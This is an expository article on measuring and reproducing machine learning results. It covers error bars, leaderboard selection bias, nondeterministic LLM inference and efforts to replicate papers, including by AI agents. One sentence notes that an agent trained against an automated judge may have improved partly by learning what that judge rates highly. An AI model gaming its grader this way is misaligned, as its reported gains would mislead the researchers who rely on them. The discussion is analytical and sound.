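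A small gap between two methods can be statistically detectable but too unreliable to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues propose counting how often the new method wins when both methods run on the same random splits. They count the improvement as real if the confidence interval for that proportion lies above 50% and reaches beyond 75%. In simulations based on their five tasks, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements and accepted about 5% of false ones. Comparing single runs missed about 75% and accepted about 10%. The 75% threshold is a convention that suited those tasks. With a true gap of 2 points and a spread of 1 point between seeds, the pneumonia team's method would win about 92% of the time.

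### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume that every test case is independent. If the 1,000 X-rays came from 250 patients with four images each, and each model did equally well on all four images of a patient, the team would effectively have only 250 independent observations. The paired standard error would double to 1.54 points and the interval would include zero again.

Tests for language models often contain groups of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction to the standard error for such tests. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the average score. It then divides the sum of these products by n², where n is the number of questions, and adds the result to the squared standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and MGSM has 250 maths problems,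 each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM.

Sampling a model's answers also adds noise, which researchers can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions are in the test. Miller warns against lowering the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, just to remove this noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall score less precise.

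An error bar also needs a label. According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should name the source of variation and state whether the bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. For five runs of the pneumonia classifier, the standard deviation is 1 point but the standard error of their average is 0.45, so a reader can't tell from an unlabelled "± 1" how precise the average is. Many papers include no error analysis. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found formal statistical inference in about 45%.

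### Unequal tuning and weak baselines

Error bars can't correct for a team tuning its own model more than the one it is compared with. Suppose neither of the two pneumonia models is better, and the accuracy of each varies across hyperparameter settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the team tries 50 settings for its own model and five for the old one, the best of the 50 should be about 2.2 points above average and the best of the five about 1.2. The new model then leads by about a point, and it will still lead in every rerun with those settings.

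Melis and colleagues re-evaluated neural networks that predict the next word in a text. When they gave an older design, the LSTM, proper safeguards against memorising its training data, it outperformed the newer models that had supposedly overtaken it. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe this and similar cases in *Position*, including a review that found no advantage of machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction. They attribute these cases to the fact that most comparisons appear in papers introducing a new method, whose authors know it much better than its competitors. The choice of datasets and measures also affects the results. In one neutral comparison of methods for predicting survival times, such choices could move almost any method to almost any rank.

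A fair comparison gives both models the same number of trials and the same range of effort, and reports the number and range used. Even then, the comparison is only approximately fair, because a method with more hyperparameters may need a longer search, and the older model may have benefited from years of tuning by others.

### Reasoning gains in small language models

In early 2025 many groups announced that additional training had made small language models better at mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined how far those gains depended on how each group ran its tests. Some of the original evaluations used one answer per problem and others used 64, and the maximum answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). A model that reaches the limit before giving its final answer scores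 zero on that problem.

Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of problems, changing only the seed that governs sampling. Two of the sets are tiny, with 40 problems in AMC'23 and 30 in AIME'24, which comes from an American school competition. One more correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 percentage points. The researchers report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the range from the lowest run to the highest, because 30 independent answers cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and no spread in their final results exceeds 9. Even so, a single run on AIME'24 can easily be 5 points off.

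Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8. A model scored lower when its prompts left out the format it had been trained on. One model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another.

The researchers then tested published models under uniform conditions, with settings tuned for each model and ten seeds for the small sets. Some had been trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Others had been trained by *supervised fine-tuning* on worked solutions from larger models. The table shows selected results as mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

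| Model | Additional training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Starting point | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| s1.1 | Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 |
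| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

The gains of 10 to 15% reported for the Open-RS models vanished. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only model trained from R1-Distill by reinforcement learning to show a robust improvement. They think FastCuRL overfitted to the older problems. Supervised fine-tuning brought large gains that carried over to AIME'25. Reinforcement learning also improved models that had not yet learned to reason in this way, but usually by less than ordinary instruction training did.

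The verdict on Open-RS3 is secure, since its gain of 1 point on AIME'24 is about half a standard error. The distinction between DeepScaleR and FastCuRL is less clear. On AIME'25, FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points has a standard error of about 2.0 over ten runs each, so it too is more than sampling noise. The paper's headline chart compares the new models with the spread of single runs of the starting model, which is too strict a standard for averages of ten runs. These error bars also don't measure how the results would change with a different 30 problems. The study covers small open models from one period and does not settle what reinforcement learning can do for larger ones.

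### Picking the best score for a leaderboard

Developers can also benefit from chance, deliberately or not, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The votes are converted into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many models there privately and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the month before it released Llama 4.

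The highest of several ratings tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best of several test scores does. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to show that even equally good versions get different ratings by chance. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

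LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena pointed out that a simulated gain of 100 points depended on the critics' arbitrary choice of spread. (*The Leaderboard Illusion* itself gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.) By LMArena's analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena added that any developer may test privately and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

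The overlap is a fair reason not to call the copies different, but it does not refute the complaint, because picking the highest score exploits differences that are only noise. A rough calculation puts the effect between the two sides' figures. The intervals of the identical copies extend about 21 points either way, so one standard error is about 11. The best of 27 equally good models would on average score about two standard errors too high, or just over 20 points. The excess halves once the model has received as many new votes as it had in testing. LMArena is also right that when versions really differ, testing helps a developer find the better one. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. This would deal with most of the bias, though not with the lack of disclosure. Both sides have an interest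 in the outcome, and several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden versions there could have been before chance could explain a published lead. The number depends on how alike the versions are, because near-copies tend to score similarly and so add less chance of a lucky result. In their main scenarios, trying 27 related versions raises the required lead as much as trying 5 to 19 independent ones. They applied the method to 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the developer had tried only one version. Adjacent models are the hardest to separate, so this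 does not discredit the ranking as a whole, but a difference of one place is usually not evidence that one model is better.

### Exploratory and confirmatory experiments

Tuning, trying several measures and dropping weak versions are legitimate ways to develop a method. They belong to *exploratory* research, in which researchers look for promising ideas and adjust their approach as results come in. *Confirmatory* research tests a claim that was fixed in advance, on data that were not used to form it. Herrmann and colleagues argue that researchers present most machine learning experiments as confirmatory when they are exploratory.

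Their case rests partly on the biases of researchers who test their own methods, and partly on a sampling problem that better statistics cannot fix. When a paper reports that a method beats its rivals on five datasets, it usually implies that the method will also win on others. That inference requires the five to be a fair sample from a defined population of datasets, and nobody has defined one. The same doubt applies to Miller's error bars, which treat test questions as random draws from an imaginary larger pool. The error bars still set a useful minimum, because a gap that could come from the random choice of questions alone is not evidence of a broader improvement.

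Herrmann and colleagues complain that journals and conferences favour new methods with better scores, and leave too little room for replications, neutral comparisons and experiments meant only to explain. They do not want less exploration. For the pneumonia team, everything up to the choice of a final classifier is exploration. A confirmatory test would begin with a written claim and a frozen model, and use X-rays from the following year. Ideally, people with no stake in the result would run it.

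### When repeated runs cost too much

One objection is that few groups have enough computing power to do all this. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours of computing for 100 runs with a separate hyperparameter search for each. Their faster scheme, one search followed by 100 runs that varied everything else, took 21 hours and still gave much better decisions than comparing single runs. But their models were small, and a developer who spends months training one large language model will not train it five times. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite researchers who consider reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning computationally infeasible.

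The objection applies only to training. The standard error over test questions, the paired comparison and the correction for groups require no additional runs, only the stored result for each question. Asking a finished model the same questions ten times takes far less compute than training it again. A developer can also repeat the training at a smaller scale, although a gain in small models may not carry over to large ones. A single large training run can provide evidence that the resulting model is better than another, but the claim that the new training method caused the improvement remains exploratory until someone repeats the training.

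## Making a result that others can reproduce

Others can repeat the pneumonia team's training only if the team shares enough, and they need a standard for how closely the two results must agree before the repeat counts as a success. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist in Norway, has proposed one scale for sharing and another for agreement. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) bases its review of the subject on both scales.

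### Degrees of reproducibility

| Type | What the authors share | What a second group must supply to repeat the pneumonia study |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | The paper | X-rays, labels and all the code |
| R2 Code | The paper and the code | X-rays and labels |
| R3 Data | The paper and the data | All the code |
| R4 Experiment | The paper, the code and the data | Computing time |

A repeat with the original code and data is the most likely to succeed, but its success proves the least because it also repeats any mistake in the code, as the civil-war papers showed. Success from the description alone, with new X-rays, proves more, but a failure from the description alone is hard to interpret because the original result, the description or the second group's code could be wrong. Semmelrock and colleagues say that more sharing strengthens reproducibility and weakens generalisability. This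 is true of a single repeat, but it gives the team no reason to withhold anything, since a second group can always ignore the code and write its own.

The scale for agreement has three degrees. *Outcome reproducibility* requires the same output or a close enough one, so the two classifiers would again label about 920 and 900 of the 1,000 images correctly. *Analysis reproducibility* lets the outputs differ as long as the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. The retrained classifiers might label 880 and 855 images correctly, but an image-by-image comparison might still favour the new one. *Interpretation reproducibility* lets the analysis differ too. The second group could compare AUC instead of accuracy and still conclude that the new classifier is better.

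Whether a repeat is close enough depends on the claim. Suppose the second group gets 915 and 905. Each score is within half a percentage point of the original, but the lead has shrunk from 20 images to 10. If the two models again disagree on 60 images, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points. That interval includes zero, so the repeat does not firmly support the claimed improvement. The team should say how closely a repeat must match the gap as well as the two scores.

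A team can also repeat its own experiment, which *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) recommends calling *repeatability*. This is a weaker test because the people who ran the experiment can fill gaps in the documentation from memory. A colleague who hasn't worked on the project, using a clean computer and only the files meant for release, will find more of those gaps.

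### What to release

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) explains which obstacle each missing piece of documentation creates. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) lists the problems that arose in attempts to repeat 22 studies. Most of the following list for the pneumonia team comes from these two papers.

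| Release | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Code for the model, the training and the scoring | The text leaves a step ambiguous and the second group guesses wrong |
| The exact version of the dataset | The group downloads a revised dataset with the same name |
| The prepared images, or the code that prepares them | Different cropping or resizing gives the model different inputs |
| A list of the patients in each set | The group tests on easier or harder patients |
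| Hyperparameters and the range searched | The group repeats a costly search and ends at other settings |
| Random seeds | Ordinary variation between runs looks like an error |
| Versions of all software | The code no longer runs, or a changed default alters the result |
| Type and number of processors, number format, batch size | Rounding differences look like an error |
| The trained model | Nobody can tell whether a lower score arose in training or in testing |
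| The output for each test image | Nobody can find the images on which two runs disagree |

Problems with data were the biggest obstacle when Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce studies. In five studies the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the paper did not explain how the data was divided. The team reproduced none of the studies with either problem.

They were also surprised to find that badly documented or incomplete code made little difference as long as there was code. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only studies that shared code could have faults in that code, and the researchers reproduced six of those seven studies. Almost any fault in code would therefore appear mainly among the successes. The statistical model behind the finding used 20 types of problem to explain 22 results, and the researchers did not test it on other studies.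 The finding is not a good reason to leave out random seeds.

### Why identical code can give different answers

Even with everything on the list, a second group may get slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can vary. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each 0.004 is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

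- From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding 0.004 again leaves 1.00.
- With the small numbers first, 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

The same thing happens in the binary formats that neural networks use. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. The sum is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if the 1 comes second. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits, both orders give the same sum for these numbers, but the order can still change the sum for others.

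A neural network adds up thousands of products for each number it computes. It usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with many cores working in parallel. One core can compute a whole sum, or several cores can each add up a part and then combine the results. Which method is faster depends on the chip and on the *batch size*, the number of inputs processed at once. A large batch has enough whole sums to keep every core busy, but when the batch is small, the software may split the sums so that no core is idle. A company that runs a language model for many users processes their requests in batches, so the order of addition for one person's question can depend on how many other people are using the service.

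*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason the same question gets different answers. Many people, including Yuan and colleagues, had instead attributed the differences to timing, with cores adding their partial sums to the total in whatever order they finish. The company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. But when it processed one row of a table alone, the result differed from that for the same row in a full batch. According to the company, nothing in the computation a language model normally uses to produce text depends on which core finishes first, although a common step in training does depend on timing.

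### Measured effects on language models

A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where its answers should be identical because it always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. From the next token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

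A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once two runs pick different words, each continues from a different text. *Reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have many more chances to diverge.

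Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four small open models. They ran each one at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer rounding than BF16.

| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
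| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B (reasoning) | AIME'24, 30 problems | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| | MATH500, 500 problems | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 9.2 points amount to fewer than three problems on a test of 30, and 12 setups give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. On MATH500, over 90% of the same model's BF16 answers diverged at some stage, but its accuracy moved by about one point, so a conclusion drawn from the 500 problems would usually have held. Answer length was less reproducible, varying by about 9,000 tokens between setups for the reasoning models on AIME'24.

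Rounding errors affect the pneumonia classifier less. It makes one calculation per X-ray, so rounding during testing can change a label only when the model's score is almost exactly at the cutoff between labels. Errors can grow more during training, because each parameter update starts from the result of the previous one.

### What a fix costs

Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip. In FP32, only 2.2% of MATH500 answers diverged, but memory use and running time were double those of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore wrote LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

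Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the original operations, 55 seconds with the rewritten ones, and 42 seconds after the engineers improved one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this method.

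A fixed order guarantees identical results only on the same type of chip with the same software. The rewritten operations still give different results on different GPU designs, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. A second group with different hardware would do better to use FP32, which makes agreement very likely but not certain. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) uses FP32 as the reference for measuring how errors build up from layer to layer in five open models.

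Exact repeats are most useful for finding mistakes. If two runs ought to be identical and are not, something in the code, data or settings must differ. Exact repeats do not make a score more representative, because they return the same score each time, while other setups would give a range of scores. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who runs a model once at temperature zero. With enough computing power, they prefer several runs with random sampling, reported with error bars. With 64 sampled answers per problem on AIME'24, the number format no longer had a consistent effect on the stability of the average.

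### Attempts to repeat published studies

Rounding explains small differences between results, but many attempts to reproduce a study fail before there are any results to compare. In a 2019 study, Raff tried to reimplement the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5%. Gundersen and colleagues think this figure is probably too high for the field as a whole. Raff chose papers relevant to his own software library, so they leaned towards statistical methods, and he became more experienced with such methods over several years. Gundersen and colleagues also report that the success rate rose to 84% after he contacted the original authors, which suggests that the authors knew much of the information missing from their papers.

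Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight of the 30 because repeating them would have required new data or special hardware. They used the original code where it existed, did not contact the authors, and allowed at most 40 hours per paper.

| Shared | Papers | All completed experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
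|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, they reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with data alone (33%). Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 49% to 97% with code and 15% to 58% without. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways.

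The definition of success was also generous. The team typically completed only some of a paper's experiments, and it completed all of them for just three papers, none of which had shared code. One paper with code counts as reproduced on the basis of one experiment out of ten. Another, with data only, counts as a partial success because one experiment agreed, although seven others failed. However, 12 attempts ran out of time, so some of the failures may be due more to the 40-hour limit than to the papers.

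Gundersen and colleagues cite a less successful attempt, in which Arvan and colleagues tried to reproduce eight papers on language processing from open code and data and succeeded with two. The gap between two out of eight and six out of seven is probably due partly to different definitions of success and different kinds of paper, so neither figure is a safe basis for a claim about machine learning in general.

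### Documentation and checklists

Repeating experiments takes too long to cover a whole field, so Coakley and colleagues measured what papers document. They had a language model read 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and excluded the 8% that were theoretical. For the rest, the model recorded which of seven items each paper mentioned: open code, open data, data splits, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in words), hardware, software versions and experimental setup. The researchers checked its answers by hand on 160 papers.

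| Share of empirical papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

From these shares, Coakley and colleagues estimate that the proportion of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They applied the success rates from Gundersen and colleagues, 6/7 for papers with code and data and 5/15 for papers with data only, to each year's papers. Nobody reran the experiments in these papers. In 2024, 64% of papers had code and data and another 27% had data only, which gives 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. Coakley and colleagues describe the result as highly uncertain. The 2024 figure would be 35% if both success rates were at the low ends of their confidence intervals, and 78% if both were at the high ends.

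The calculation also counts every paper with private data as a failure, although the researchers say they exclude such papers. Excluding them would give about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, a much smaller rise. Some increase is likely under any plausible rates because many more papers now share code, but the estimate of its size depends on 22 attempts to repeat papers published between 2012 and 2016.

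Conferences had meanwhile introduced reproducibility checklists, on which authors state whether they have shared code, described their data and so on. NeurIPS was the first of the five to do so, in 2019. To see whether the checklists helped, Coakley and colleagues fitted trend lines to each of the seven items at each conference, before and after its checklist (or, at one conference, an optional statement). The trend was steeper afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. Most of the improvement was already under way before the checklists. Hardware was the exception, and at NeurIPS the share of papers that described it grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 afterwards.

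Checklists may still be useful despite this result. Gundersen and colleagues cite Pineau and colleagues' finding that code sharing became more common when NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, introduced their checklists. A comparison of slopes would not detect a single jump in the first year followed by growth at the old rate. Items that most papers already documented had little room to keep rising, and the "after" trend at ICML is based on only two years. But the study by Gundersen and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the checklists caused the rise in sharing.

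A paper can also link to code that doesn't cover all its results. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Code was available for 87 of them, but there were only eight papers where the agent found the code behind every result it tried to trace. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or mismatches between the code and the text. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these, judged two incorrect and another ten trivial, and accepted the other 108.

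The researchers checked for false alarms, but not for problems that the agent missed. The count of eight papers is also not an estimate of how many papers other researchers could reproduce, since Gundersen and colleagues could often reproduce results with incomplete code.

### Reproduction by AI agents

Agents can also rerun experiments. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, volunteers used coding agents to try to reproduce papers from that year's ICML and published a logbook of each attempt (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, ran the event with alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

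An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of these papers. The organisers had extracted about 16 claims per paper, so this standard is easy to meet. The judge counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, it found at least one claim that an attempt had falsified or contested. Different teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

These percentages describe the logbooks more than the papers. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification of a claim earned two points, and a "toy-scale" test, on less data or a much weaker model, earned one. Many participants had little computing power, and the organisers offered $20 of credit to each of the first 750 who applied. Participants could also earn points without publishing the record of what the agent had done. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave a small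 model five maths problems and offered the result as toy-scale evidence on five claims in a paper about recommending AI agents to users, though so few problems can hardly test such claims. Another participant, who had rebuilt the leaderboard from its records, remarked in a thread begun by the runner-up, ProCreations, that the 58-point gap between first and second place had nothing to do with whether any paper held up.

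The event was more useful for finding individual errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code optimised a different objective from the one in its theory. Some authors confirmed the problems and began correcting them. Human reviewers found that other supposed falsifications were wrong. Abid concludes that agents can help with the growing volume of papers but still need people to spot flawed assumptions.

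Even if agents get better at replicating research, their work will still need to be checked, and how to do so remains unsettled. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not trained on. An automated judge supplied the reward during training, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge rates highly, although Hughes reports that its ratings agree with people's. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, use a more independent standard, the problems that people had reported while trying to run the code of 1,149 papers.

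### Closed models that change or disappear

Suppose the pneumonia team had used a company's language model to turn radiologists' reports into the labels "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The team could share its code and instructions but not the model. A second group might get different labels if the company updated the model, and could not repeat this step if the company withdrew it. Even an unchanged model may produce different labels for the same report when the company's servers are busier.

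The team can reduce the problem by recording the model's exact version and the date, and by saving every request and answer. Others can then repeat all the later steps with the saved labels and check a sample of the labels against the original reports, but they cannot find out whether the model would produce the same labels again. The team can avoid the problem by using an open model and storing its parameters with the data, though an open model may label the reports less accurately.

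How much a model's withdrawal matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a certain way of asking for labels works well, a second group can test it on another model, and success there would be stronger evidence than an exact repeat. Hugging Face's event likewise counted a documented switch to a comparable open model as a full reproduction, unless the model itself was the paper's contribution. A claim about one closed model cannot be tested on another. It is an observation of a product on a certain date, which can be valuable but may be impossible to check later. Gundersen and colleagues add that outsiders cannot investigate what causes an effect in a model whose code and training data are secret.

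### Refutation tracks and checks after publication

Researchers who fail to reproduce a result often have nowhere prominent to publish the attempt. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes that conferences create a track for such work. It argues that flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them, and that awarding a prize to a flawed paper encourages others to be less rigorous. One contested paper is *Privacy for Free*, which other researchers publicly disputed after it won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022.

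A refutation can also be wrong. The published critiques of the first civil-war paper, for example, missed its main error, and several "falsifications" at the ICML event did not hold up when reviewed. A track would need reviewers who examine the critic's code as closely as the original code, and it would need to give the original authors a right of reply. The extra checking would take time from reviewers, who are already in short supply. The track could also attract people who want to embarrass a rival or who pick easy targets.

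If a track accepted only refutations, a researcher who spent a month on a replication could publish it only if it failed, and so would have a reason to stop looking for mistakes in the replication once it had failed. Conferences now create a similar incentive by rewarding positive results. Accepting careful replications whatever their outcome, ideally based on a plan that reviewers approve before the work starts, would remove that incentive. It would also produce many confirmations that few people want to read, which is perhaps why conferences have been slow to accept them.

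Some checks could happen before publication. Gundersen and colleagues want authors to share code and data by default and justify any exception, and they suggest that conferences might reject papers with poor justifications. Coakley and colleagues also favour sharing by default. They note that 27% of papers in 2024 used open data but kept their code private, even though the usual reasons for withholding data, such as patient privacy, rarely apply to code. Companies may still object that sharing code gives away a commercial advantage. A strict rule could also lead authors to upload token code that satisfies a checklist but doesn't reproduce their results. Iversen and colleagues propose that authors run an automated audit before submission and that reviewers run one afterwards. This would at least show reviewers which results have no accompanying code.

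## Testing whether a model works beyond its own data

A second group can confirm the 92% score by rerunning the pneumonia team's code on the same 1,000 X-rays, but this doesn't show how well the classifier works on other X-rays. It might do worse on the next 1,000 patients at the same two hospitals if the first 1,000 X-rays happened to be easy to classify. It might also do worse at a third hospital, where the patients and equipment differ. The team can use the test set alone to estimate a limit on the first drop, but needs data from elsewhere to assess the second.

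### New cases from the same source

Hoeffding's inequality, a result from probability theory, limits the gap between a test score and the accuracy that an unlimited test would give. If a team tests one finished model on n cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is no larger than

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limit is √(3.69/2,000), or 4.3 percentage points. The standard error from the earlier comparison gives a narrower margin of 1.7 points, but this approximation becomes unreliable for small test sets and for accuracies near 100%. Hoeffding's limit holds for any accuracy and any number of cases.

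If the team scores 100 models on the test set and publishes the best, the limit has to hold for all 100 at once. Allowing each model a hundredth of the risk replaces δ with δ/100, and the margin grows to 6.4 points. With 10,000 models it would grow only to 8.0 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. These margins assume that the team listed its candidates before it saw any test score. If the team builds each new version in response to the last score, the list has to include every version it might have built.

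The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. In the earlier example of 250 patients with four X-rays each, images from the same patient are not independent, so n would be 250 rather than 1,000 and the margin would be 8.6 points. If the distribution changes, the formula no longer applies, and adjusting n does not fix this.

### A rebuilt test of photographs

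Even a careful attempt to draw new cases from the same source can produce a different distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-classification benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. The accuracy of the best model on the original ImageNet test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

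Let A be a model's accuracy, S and S′ the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the distributions behind them. The drop then has three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The last bracket is the effect of chance in sampling the new images. With 10,000 images, it can explain about one percentage point of the drop. The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning models on the old test. If that effect were large, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones, but they lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the middle bracket, a difference between the distributions. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models came close to their original scores. This is evidence against Roth's view that reuse of the old test caused the drop.

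Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the difference to how the rebuilders matched the difficulty of the old images. The rebuilders used the share of labellers who agreed that a label fitted, which is a noisy measure when there are few labellers per image, so some hard images passed as easy ones. After measuring again and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop. The replication is therefore weak evidence that the models had learned something peculiar to the old photographs, but it does more to show that a small change in how people select images can move a score by more than most published improvements.

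### Kinds of distribution shift

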